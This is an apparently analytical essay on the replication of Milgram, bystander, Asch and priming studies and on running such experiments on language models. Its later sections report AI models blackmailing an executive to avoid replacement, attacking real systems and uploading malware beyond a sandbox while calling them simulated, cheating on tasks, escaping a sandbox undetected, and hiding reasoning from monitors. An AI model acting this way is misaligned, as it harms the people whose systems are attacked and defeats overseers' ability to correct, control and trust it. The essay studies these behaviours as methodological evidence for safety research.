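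Doliński thinks the learner's distance and the experimenter's distance interact, so that people are most likely to spare the learner when he is in the room and the experimenter isn't. Testing this requires the rates in each of the four conditions, which the totals don't provide. Obedience also has little room to rise in the classic arrangement, where people pressed an average of more than 9.8 of the ten switches. This ceiling could hide part of an effect in one condition and make the effect look larger in another.

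### How many contrasts researchers have rerun

Haslam and colleagues found eight factors that reliably affected obedience in Milgram's data. A factor counts as rerun here if a later study compared two levels of it in a situation where participants seemed to be harming someone. This standard is generous because it includes the Dutch job interviews as well as shock experiments. It also includes David Mantell's 1971 study in Munich, where 85 per cent of men obeyed orders to the end but only 7 per cent went that far when they chose the shocks themselves.

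| Factor | Later comparison | Obedience |
|---|---|---|
| No order to raise the shocks | Mantell | 85% with orders, 7% without |
| Peers refuse | Burger | 70% without refusal, 63% with it |
| | Meeus and Raaijmakers | 92% without refusal, 16% with it |
| Experimenter away | SWPS University | 86% present, 74% away |
| | Meeus and Raaijmakers | 92% present, 36% away |
| Learner closer | SWPS University | 88% in another room, 71% in the same room |
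| Someone else presses the switches | Kilham and Mann | 28% for executants, 54% for transmitters |
| Experimenters disagree | No well-known rerun | |
| Learner is a friend or relative | No well-known rerun | |
| Apparent participant in charge | No well-known rerun | |

Researchers have retested five of the eight effects. Four went in the same direction as in Milgram's experiments, and the result for peers is mixed. The effect sizes are harder to compare because the studies used different harms and stopping points. Kilham and Mann's comparison is also confounded because executants took their orders from a supposed fellow participant.

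Researchers have retested at least two of the six factors that had no reliable effect in Milgram's data. The participants' sex usually makes no difference. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) tested the prestige of the setting by running the experiment inside and outside a university, and found no significant effect, as Milgram had in Bridgeport. This brings the number of factors retested to at least seven of the 14. Most comparisons between Milgram's conditions still rest on a single group of 20 or 40 people from the early 1960s.

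Much of the newer work tests factors Milgram never tried. In Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb says that he and Doliński tested about 700 people in 15 variations over nearly a decade, hoping to find what makes people less obedient. They had the most success with a short questionnaire that gave the teacher and the learner a sense of unity, a condition that resembles Milgram's variation with friends and relatives but does not replicate it. In *Authority Knows No Gender*, Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero (2025) varied the experimenter's gender among 80 people and found that 88 per cent obeyed a woman and 90 per cent a man. If the two groups were equal in size, the confidence interval extends about 14 points either side of that difference, so a moderate effect remains possible.

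### Bystanders

The bystander effect lies between strong and subtle manipulations, because people know that others are present but usually deny that this influenced them. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom to what were actually recorded voices, one of which seemed to have a seizure. When participants thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent with one other listener and 31 per cent with four others.

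The finding that people are less likely to help when others are present has replicated. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies, particularly when an attacker was present.

A 2019 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues seemed to contradict this. They examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and somebody was more likely to step in when more people were present.

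The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Darley and Latané measured the chance that a given bystander helps, while Philpot measured the chance that the victim gets help from anyone. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, independently of the others, the victim's chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Darley and Latané's experiment, each listener's chance of helping fell from 85 per cent when alone to 62 per cent with two listeners and 31 per cent with five. If listeners act independently, the victim's chance of getting help hardly changes, at 85 per cent with one listener, 86 per cent with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84 per cent with five (1 − 0.69⁵). Independence is a reasonable assumption for students who could not see or hear one another's reactions, but a poor one for a street, where one person's intervention can encourage others or make their help unnecessary.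 Philpot's footage cannot show whether crowds make individuals less helpful, because nobody assigned people to large or small crowds and the conflicts that draw a crowd may be more serious.

### Found coins and hidden words

The dime study that Doris and Stich cite dates from 1972, when Alice Isen and Paula Levin left dimes in the coin-return slots of some public telephones. Only 16 callers found a dime and 25 did not. Those who found one were 84 percentage points more likely to help, a larger difference than almost any between Milgram's conditions. Blevins and Murphy repeated the experiment in 1974, and Weyant and Clark in 1977, and neither pair found the effect. Their results do not rule out a modest influence of good mood on helping, but an effect near 84 points should have been obvious to them, and the study is a striking example for philosophers because its effect was so large.

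John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words linked to old age, such as "wrinkle" and "Florida". In the first of their two walking experiments, which had 30 students, those given old-age words took an average of 8.28 seconds to walk down a corridor, and those given neutral words took 7.30 seconds. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no difference. They then told some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect the opposite. People given the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters may have been giving signals without realising it, which would make the original effect partly a demand characteristic.

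In the Many Labs projects, many teams repeated the same experiments with identical materials. The first project, published in 2014, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 groups. Ten effects replicated clearly and one weakly. The two that failed both involved incidental cues: an American flag meant to make people more conservative, and a picture of money meant to make them more favourable to the existing social system. This fits the view that subtle manipulations replicate badly.

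Other results from the same project fit it less well. People chose differently depending on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths, and their estimates shifted towards an arbitrary number they had just read. Both effects replicated. Participants saw the words and numbers, but most presumably did not realise how these affected their answers. The usual distinction does not specify whether a manipulation counts as subtle when people notice the cue but not its influence.

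The second Many Labs project, published in 2018, tested 28 effects with more than 15,000 people, and about half replicated. Most of the failed effects were close to zero nearly everywhere, which weakens the common defense that a failed effect works only in certain populations.

Strong manipulations can also fail, even one as obvious as making someone a prison guard. *Manufacturing Pessimism* notes that coercion did not take hold in the BBC Prison Study, where nobody coached the guards. This supports the suspicion that the coaching in the Stanford Prison Experiment mattered more than the role.

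## Obedience and conformity experiments run on language models

Grzyb and Doliński took nearly a decade to run their variations on Milgram's procedure. Researchers can run a written version on a language model thousands of times, and several teams have done so.

In an early attempt in 2023, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai reran several classic experiments on language models. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) reports that models of the GPT-3 generation reproduced the broad pattern of obedience. But the Milgram part of the 2023 study used only one model, text-davinci-002, which predates modern safety training, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

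### Eleven models at the shock machine

In May 2026 Pihlakas and Dagohoy published a much larger rerun with 11 open-weight models. Each model played the teacher, Alice, while a fixed script supplied the lines of the experimenter and the learner, Bob. The experimenter read out two words, and Bob repeated them in either the right or the wrong order. After each mistake the experimenter told Alice to press the next of 12 buttons. Bob called the first shocks barely perceptible, said "Ouch" at buttons 5 and 6, asked to stop at 9 and 10, and stopped responding after 11. The model had to begin each reply with PRESSED or REFUSE and could then add a comment.

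The experimenter had five prods and, unlike Milgram's, did not start again from the first each time the model hesitated, so the sixth refusal ended the run. A model that hesitated once at each of six buttons would therefore count as disobedient, although a person who did the same in Milgram's laboratory could still have gone to the end.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three factors. They either kept the model's earlier comments in the conversation or deleted them, leaving only the words PRESSED and REFUSE. The last prod was either Milgram's or a threat to shut the model down. In half the conditions, the program answered PRESSED on the model's behalf at every odd-numbered button. They ran all eight combinations 30 times with each model, for a total of 2,640 runs.

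The last button was reached in 800 runs, or 30 per cent. Adding up the published counts gives the effect of each factor:

| Factor | Reached the last button | Reached the last button | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier comments | Kept: 330 of 1,320 (25.0%) | Deleted: 470 of 1,320 (35.6%) | 10.6 points |
| Inserted presses | None: 341 of 1,320 (25.8%) | Every other button: 459 of 1,320 (34.8%) | 8.9 points |
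| Last prod | Milgram's: 394 of 1,320 (29.8%) | Shutdown threat: 406 of 1,320 (30.8%) | 0.9 points |

The crossed design also shows a possible interaction between inserted presses and comments. Inserting presses raised the rate by 12 points when the comments stayed in the conversation and by 6 points when they didn't. One likely reason is that inserted presses come without comments, so when comments are kept, inserting presses both adds presses and lowers the share that have a comment.

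Models varied widely around these averages. LFM2-24B reached the last button in 230 of its 240 runs and Kimi-K2.5 in none. Three models account for 615 of the 800 runs that reached it. In the condition closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no inserted presses, 65 of 330 runs (20 per cent) reached the end, and 63 of those came from the same three models. Eight of the 11 models stopped, on average, before button 9 in this condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's statement that most models reached or approached the final shock therefore describes each model's most obedient run better than its typical one.

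With differences this large, the number of models matters more than the number of runs. Deleting comments raised the number of completed runs in nine models, lowered it by one run in another, and left Kimi at zero. If deletion had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 50. Inserting presses produced the same split. The direction of both effects is therefore fairly certain for models of this kind, but their size is not. DeepSeek-V3 finished 66 of 120 runs without its comments and 8 of 120 with them, while LFM2-24B barely changed because it nearly always finished even with them.

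Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that language models tend to continue whatever pattern they see, so that a column of PRESSED makes another PRESSED more likely. The effect of deleting comments fits this idea, but it also fits a simpler explanation: the comments contained objections, and a model that can still read its objections is more likely to act on them. The researchers propose also hiding the model's earlier actions, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

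The effect of inserted presses is harder to interpret, because they also halved the number of times the model could refuse. A model with a 10 per cent chance of ending the run at each decision would get through 12 decisions 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²) and six decisions 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), even if the inserted presses had no influence on its choices.

The shutdown threat had almost no effect overall, but many runs never reached it. It came only after a fifth refusal, and the two versions were identical until then. Like Milgram's fourth prod, it was tested only on subjects that had already resisted the earlier pressure.

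No condition started with a severe shock, so the experiment also does not establish that the small steps between buttons caused the obedience, as Pihlakas and Dagohoy acknowledge. They report that models expressed distress while continuing to press the buttons, but they have not yet counted how often this happened.

### Refusals that did not count

Some models refused in a way that the program could not read. If a reply fitted none of the expected formats, the program deleted it and prompted the model again, up to ten times. Depending on the condition, 33 to 62 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's replies and 32 to 48 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's were unreadable. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals but have not checked.

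Asking again can turn a reluctant model into an obedient one. Imagine a model that refuses in the wrong format 70 per cent of the time and presses the button the other 30 per cent. The chance of at least one press in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

The records would show a model that pressed the button 97 per cent of the time. The program counted ten unreadable replies in a row as a refusal, and 42 of gpt-oss-120b's 240 runs ended that way.

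The rules for classifying replies were also biased toward obedience. When a reply did not start with an expected word, the program searched it for "pressed" before searching for "refuse". It would therefore have recorded the reply "This button should not be pressed" as a press.

Ziv Ben-Zion's team at the University of Haifa tested two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a version of Kimi, and the models continued to 450 volts in 79 per cent of 80 runs. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers deliberately gave it another chance to continue by telling it to imagine that it was human. Ben-Zion describes the study in a CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*.

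This instruction acts as an extra prod for models that have just refused. It also changes what the experiment measures, since a model asked to imagine being human may write what it expects a human to do, and Milgram's participants famously obeyed. Ben-Zion does not say in the interview how many runs needed the instruction. If many did, the 79 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the models behave as themselves.

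The 80 runs also came from only four models. If three models finished all 20 of their runs and the fourth finished 3 of 20, the total would be 63 of 80, or 79 per cent. Milgram's 65 per cent is also a poor benchmark for this figure, because Haslam and colleagues found a much lower rate across his conditions.

Afterwards the models rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that they knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway. The ratings show that the models could rank the harms, but not whether they had treated the student in the next room as real, which is the question Orne and Holland raised about Milgram's participants. The researchers did not tell the models that the scenario was a simulation, but a model could have guessed.

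### Pressure without the shock machine

Other researchers have applied Milgram's kinds of pressure outside his experimental setting. The preprint *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* covers about ten million answers from 20 models to medical cases. Some cases were invented and offered a safe and an unsafe option. Others were real hospital discharge recommendations to which the researchers had added an unsafe request. Each case came in a neutral version or with one of six pressures: authority, transfer of responsibility, urgency, threat, conformity or depersonalization. Some versions also included a short reminder to verify the instruction or escalate it if it seemed unsafe.

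Without the reminder, 16.6 per cent of all answers were potentially harmful. Authority and the transfer of responsibility produced the most harmful answers, and the neutral version produced the fewest. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, which seems to be an earlier version of the preprint, gives a rate of 14.3 to 16.0 per cent for the neutral version. If the neutral version and the six pressure versions each had the same number of runs, the pressure versions averaged about 17 per cent, only one to three points more than the neutral one.

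Most of the harmful answers would therefore probably have occurred without social pressure. Harmful answers were most common in the hospital discharge cases, at 46.6 per cent without the reminder, but those cases apparently included the unsafe request whether or not the researchers added pressure. The reminder had a larger effect than the average pressure, cutting the overall rate of harmful answers from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent. With ten million answers, even a difference of a fraction of a percentage point is statistically significant, so statistical significance doesn't show which effects are large enough to matter.

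In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied authority in conversations between two copies of a model. They gave the copies jobs of unequal rank, such as principal and teacher or manager and employee, and had one ask the other for something that models are supposed to refuse. Some of these requests were low stakes, such as telling a dirty joke (Science News, *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*).

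All six models complied more often when the request came from the higher-status character. The rates were 5.2 to 8.1 per cent for low-status requesters and 7.4 to 11.5 per cent for high-status ones, with gaps of 2.0 to 3.7 points. These comparisons had no control in which the two characters had equal status, so it is unclear whether high status raised compliance or low status reduced it.

The comparison also confounds the requester's role with the responder's, because principals make requests only of teachers and teachers only of principals. A model playing a teacher might comply more than one playing a principal, whoever is asking. Vijjini and colleagues could check this by having principals make requests of other principals. They already generated conversations between equals for another part of the study, on whether speakers adopt each other's style.

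In a check of the status manipulation, people saw the intended difference in 96.5 per cent of the pairs. The outcome measure is weaker. A language model judged whether each reply complied, and human raters agreed with it in 80 per cent of the cases they checked. If the judge mistook one refusal in 20 for compliance, the measured compliance rate would be about 5 per cent even if no reply complied. Such mistakes would create a gap between the two conditions only if the judge made more of them when the requester had high status, which is possible if it could identify the roles from the conversation.

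Changing a character's authority in a scenario can change other things too. In the forum post *coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, models from every developer except Anthropic were highly coercive when the prompt made them another AI's manager rather than its peer. The same change also made models more likely to recognise the situation as a test.

### Two conformity experiments

Two conformity studies seem to contradict each other. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) reported almost no conformity in three open models unless the prompt named the experiment. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) reported conformity in all six leading models tested.

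Bose had five scripted participants give the same wrong answer before the model replied. He crossed two factors. The prompt either called the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or presented it as a routine exercise, and the task used either Asch's lines or strings of invented symbols. With 120 critical trials per condition, these are the shares of answers that followed the group:

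| Model | Lines, not named | Lines, named | Symbols, not named | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

The label accounted for the whole change in gpt-oss-120B, the only model whose behaviour changed. When the model conformed, it sometimes gave the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group, so in those cases it had not misjudged the lines. Bose notes that the label may work as an instruction, since its wording includes "conformity". The model's conformity rate of 83.3 per cent was far above the 36.8 per cent that Asch found, so it was not simply reproducing the textbook figure.

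Rajasekaran and Vasileiou chose a task without a single correct answer. Models filled the gap in sentences such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first did this 100 times, which showed which words it favoured. GPT-6 Luna, for example, most often wrote "relentless". The model then chose between words, first alone and then after seeing the answers of other supposed participants, who all picked the word it had chosen less often. The measure is

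shift = share choosing the group's word with the group − share choosing it alone

With ten others answering, the average shift was 49 points when the group picked another word that the model often wrote. It was 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, 24 points for a word somewhat less close in meaning, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The shift grew with the number of others up to five and then levelled off, much as Asch's error rate levelled off after three.

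| | Bose | Rajasekaran and Vasileiou |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match lines or symbols | Choose a word for a sentence |
| Group's answer | Clearly wrong | From equally plausible to implausible |
| Models | Three open models | Six frontier models |
| Others answering | 5 | 1, 2, 5 or 10 |
| Naming the experiment | Varied | Not a factor |

Differences in the task could explain much of the disagreement. Other people's choices are some evidence about which of two good words fits a sentence better, but they are no reason to change a correct answer about the length of a line. If so, the results for Bose's unnamed condition and for the implausible words are consistent, because in both cases the group recommended something the model had no reason to accept. Asch's participants also followed small errors more readily than large ones, though they sometimes followed large ones too.

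The same influence can also produce very different shifts depending on how likely the model was to choose the word on its own. Suppose that seeing the group's answers multiplies the odds of choosing its word by 20. A word the model picks 30 per cent of the time on its own would rise to 90 per cent, a shift of 60 points. A word it picks 0.1 per cent of the time would rise to only 2 per cent. So a shift near zero for implausible words doesn't prove that the group had no influence.

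Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate switching to one of the model's own alternatives with informational influence, and switching to a word it had never written with normative influence. This uses Deutsch and Gerard's terms loosely. A near-synonym can be a good answer even if the model did not produce it in 100 attempts, so switching to it may also mean treating the others' answers as evidence. Neither of the 2026 studies varied who could see the answers, which is how Deutsch and Gerard separated the two kinds of influence.

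The rest of the disagreement could come from the labelling or from the models, since the two studies had no models in common. Researchers could test this by giving the same frontier models both tasks, with and without the name of the experiment. If the difference between the tasks explains the disagreement, those models should resist the wrong lines and follow the plausible words even when the experiment isn't named.

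### Disposition, recall, role-play or instruction

Rerunning a classic experiment on a language model may measure a disposition, meaning a tendency that would also appear in other situations with the same pressures. It may instead measure recall, because models learn from text that describes these experiments and their results. The model may also be playing a role or doing what it thinks the experimenter wants.

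If conformity came from recall of Asch's experiment, it should fall when the content is new. In another part of Bose's study, the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials with lines but only 3.8 per cent with invented symbols, which fits this explanation. However, Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when working alone, so the two tasks were not equally difficult. For gpt-oss-120B, conformity fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 per cent, so recall of the line task cannot be the whole explanation.

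Describing the model's character can determine its behaviour regardless of the situation being tested. Telling a model that it values harmony comes close to telling it to agree, and a sentence describing it as sceptical and independent eliminated conformity in all three models. In a separate experiment on returning favours, the agreeable character always complied with a burdensome request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not they had received a favour first.

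Bose also ran gpt-oss-120B through other classic experiments, and no single explanation accounts for the results. Like people, the model chose a sure outcome over a gamble more often when the prompt framed the choice as gains rather than losses, but only when the prompt also named the experiment. The effect was 62 points in the textbook scenario and 79 in an invented one, whereas verbatim recall would predict a larger effect in the textbook scenario. The model might have learned the general outline of such experiments, but each figure comes from a single scenario.

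People often persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The model showed essentially no such tendency, even when told that this was the subject of the study, so acting out whatever experiment the prompt names doesn't explain all the results either.

When Bose asked the same model to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, it refused in up to 24 per cent of trials. He missed this at first because his program did not recognise curly apostrophes and recorded the refusals as unreadable. Naming the study made refusals more common when the groups were based on real painters and less common when they were based on a coin toss. The remaining answers therefore came from a different selection of trials in each condition, so comparing them could mislead even if the program read every answer correctly.

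None of the shock experiments on models used Bose's two controls. Pihlakas and Dagohoy changed the names and the number of buttons, but their version is still easily recognisable as Milgram's and includes his last prod almost word for word. A model that recognises the experiment might continue because Milgram's participants did, or refuse because the usual moral is that they should have stopped. It would also have good reason to think nobody is being hurt, since accounts of the experiment explain that the learner was acting. But recall alone cannot explain the range from 0 to 230 completed runs out of 240, unless the models differ greatly in how they use what they recall.

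Similar rates of obedience or conformity in models and people are weak evidence of similar causes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared how 374 people and four models rated the morality of 30 actions on a scale from −4 to 4. Each model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.97 or higher. The researchers then altered a few words in each description to change its meaning. People rated a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners at 2.6 and a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted ones at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81.

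Across all 30 actions, the rewording moved human ratings by an average of 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. Even the ratings from Centaur, which was trained on about ten million responses from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25. All four models are now old, and newer ones may handle such changes better. The methodological point holds either way, because agreement on familiar material did not predict agreement on slightly altered material. A model that matches Milgram's 65 per cent obedience rate might therefore respond quite differently from people once a researcher moves the learner or removes the experimenter.

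Repeated runs of a model also vary less than people do. Human ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, compared with 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini. Milgram's participants differed enough for researchers to ask what sort of person refuses, whereas thirty runs of Kimi-K2.5 are more like thirty sessions with one participant. For this reason, Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists against using models in place of human participants.

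That advice still allows reruns meant to learn about models, but their results have to stand without support from the human ones. An obedience rerun could do this by adding Bose's two factors, naming the experiment in half of the runs and replacing the shock machine with an unfamiliar form of harm in half. The experimenter could also mislabel the task in some runs, for instance by calling it a study of memory for prices. If a model continued equally often in every version, recall and the label would be unlikely to explain its behavior.

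## What carries over to scenario experiments on AI models

When an AI model misbehaves more often in one version of a scenario than in another, researchers attribute the difference to the factor they changed, as Milgram did. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The two versions differ only in that factor.
2. The runs are comparable, and there are enough of them to rule out chance.
3. The model takes both versions equally seriously as real situations.
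4. The researcher has reported every version, including those with dull results.

It is easier to give models identical treatment than people, but harder to convince them that a situation is real.

### Changing one thing in a text

Milgram could not make his actors perform identically in every session, and replacing them may itself have lowered obedience. A written scenario changes only where the researcher edits it, so no actor can get tired, improvise a prod or become more persistent over the months.

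Keeping the meaning constant is harder. If one version says that the agent's manager is in the office and the other says that she is on a flight, the edit removes her supervision. But it also means that the agent cannot ask her a question, suggests that the matter could wait until she lands, and may look like a detail that a test designer would invent. Milgram's telephone condition had a similar problem. A researcher who works with models can run extra versions to separate these effects, such as one in which the manager is on the flight but answers messages.

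An edit can also change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about Claude models that had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The investigators restarted one model from a late point in its attack, and it backed off within ten actions in 5.5 per cent of restarts. When they wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, stating that the environment was real, it always backed off. With a neutral opening, it backed off in 14 per cent of restarts, so the fair baseline for the statement about reality is 14 per cent rather than 5.5.

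The position of a sentence matters too. The investigators reminded Claude Mythos 5, another of the models, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90 per cent of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. If a researcher put such a reminder early in one scenario and late in another, they could easily mistake the effect of its position for the effect of some other difference between the scenarios.

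### Many runs of one scenario

Milgram had to match groups of different people by age and occupation, whereas a researcher testing an AI model can start the same model from the same point in every version of a scenario. The researcher can also run the versions in random order on the same day. Doing both removes two of the main weaknesses of Milgram's comparisons.

Scenario experiments on AI models are also easy to repeat, and repetition is necessary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, so a single run would probably have shown nothing wrong.

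The 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from 9 to 33 per cent, but it covers only the chance variation between runs of this exercise. A different exercise, or the same one in other words, could have a rate far outside it. A thousand runs of one scenario are still one scenario. If a researcher writes *k* wordings and runs each *n* times, the standard error of the average misbehaviour rate is

√(B²/k + W²/(kn))

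where B is the spread of the true rates between wordings and W is the spread between runs of the same wording. Adding runs shrinks only the second term. Suppose B is 15 percentage points and W is 50, the value for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time. One wording with 1,000 runs then has a standard error of 15 points, while 20 wordings with 50 runs each have one of less than 4, for the same number of runs.

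The wording of a scenario seems to affect results. Bose cites a study of eleven cognitive biases in eight models, in which differences in wording added more uncertainty than chance variation did for most of the biases, so he did not treat his own 41,904 trials as independent. UK AISI also lists the small number of scenarios as one of the limits of its safety tests.

### Whether the model takes the situation as real

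Most of Milgram's participants said afterwards they had thought the shocks were at least probably real. Current models often raise the possibility of a test unprompted. This is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, whether the model says so or researchers infer it. UK AISI discussed the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, but researchers can hardly assume that it takes a scenario at face value.

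A model's behaviour in a scenario might depend heavily on whether it thinks the scenario is real. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, a model with access to a company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

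If belief caused the whole gap, any edit that made the model call the situation a test in an additional 20 per cent of its runs would lower blackmail by about 10 percentage points (0.2 × 48.6), whatever else the edit did. But the researchers did not assign the model's beliefs. The model may have been more likely to call the situation real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail, in which case the stated belief was partly a result of the decision.

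Researchers can manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested more directly than a person's. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. In one experiment from the card, researchers suppressed an internal signal the model uses to tell tests from ordinary conversations. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and random changes of the same kind had much less effect. This is better evidence than the blackmail figures that suspicion can restrain a model, although the signal may also carry other information.

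Telling a model that it is in a test has given mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that invited cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls these results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work.

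*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect purposes. All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

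These results resemble the demand characteristics that troubled Asch and Orne. A model may ignore a warning it would heed in real use if it interprets the scenario as a test of persistence, or be unusually careful if it interprets the scenario as a test of ethics. This is a problem for factor experiments because an edit to the scenario may change that interpretation. For example, giving the victim a name could make a routine office exercise look like a test of compassion.

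### Real systems that models called simulated

The models in Anthropic's September assessment made the opposite mistake of treating a real environment as simulated. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that the environment was simulated.

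In July, Anthropic had said that models carried out such attacks because they apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation in September. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

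The investigators then restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45 per cent. Only a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet stopped it from continuing the same way, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22 per cent of runs.

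The blackmail figures suggest that a model's view of what is real strongly affects its behaviour, but here behaviour barely changed despite a large change in what the model wrote. Mythos 5 may have been indifferent to the harm, or it may have written that the internet might be real while still thinking this unlikely. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for indifference. In its replications of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

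Such answers are unreliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when Anthropic's investigators described their question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent when they did not. Models also differ in how much their behaviour depends on believing that a scenario is real. The model that always backed off when its reasoning began with a statement that the environment was real never did so when the statement called it a simulation. A researcher therefore has to test the effect of belief on the particular model being studied.

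Participants in Milgram's laboratory who thought the shocks were fake were right and hurt nobody by continuing, but an AI agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation can cause real damage. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its situation is simulated. This is sensible for judging whether a model is safe, but a comparison between two versions of a scenario is still unreliable if one seems more real than the other.

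Researchers also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal its suspicions, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and that OpenAI's agents wrote much less once they knew they were being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

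Researchers can also start from real situations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes taking conversations that users had with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having a new model continue them. This should make the situations more believable and more typical. But the researcher can't choose which factors the conversations contain, and editing a conversation to vary one factor may make it look artificial.

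### A full record

Milgram ran only 23 conditions and left five of them, including condition 24, out of his book. A researcher can try a hundred prompts on an AI model in an afternoon and publish only the one that produced blackmail. If 20 edits to a prompt have no effect, and each is tested independently at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one appears statistically significant.

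A full record would therefore include every draft of the scenario and show which comparison the researcher had chosen before seeing any results. It would give the exact model, its settings and the date, since a company can change a model without changing its name. It would also give the number of runs of each version, the scoring rules, and separate counts of refusals, unreadable replies and excluded runs. Complete transcripts would let other people score the runs again.

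An AISI result shows why researchers should count refusals separately. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm. Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 per cent of all its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 45). Reports should give both success rates for every model they compare, because the 45 per cent figure measures how good the model was at escaping and the 16 per cent figure measures how often it escaped when asked.

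Bose comes fairly close to this standard. He fixed his measures before collecting data, logged refusals separately, released every trial, and published the scoring rule he later abandoned. His plan also lists 14 effects, so readers can see that he completed only five.

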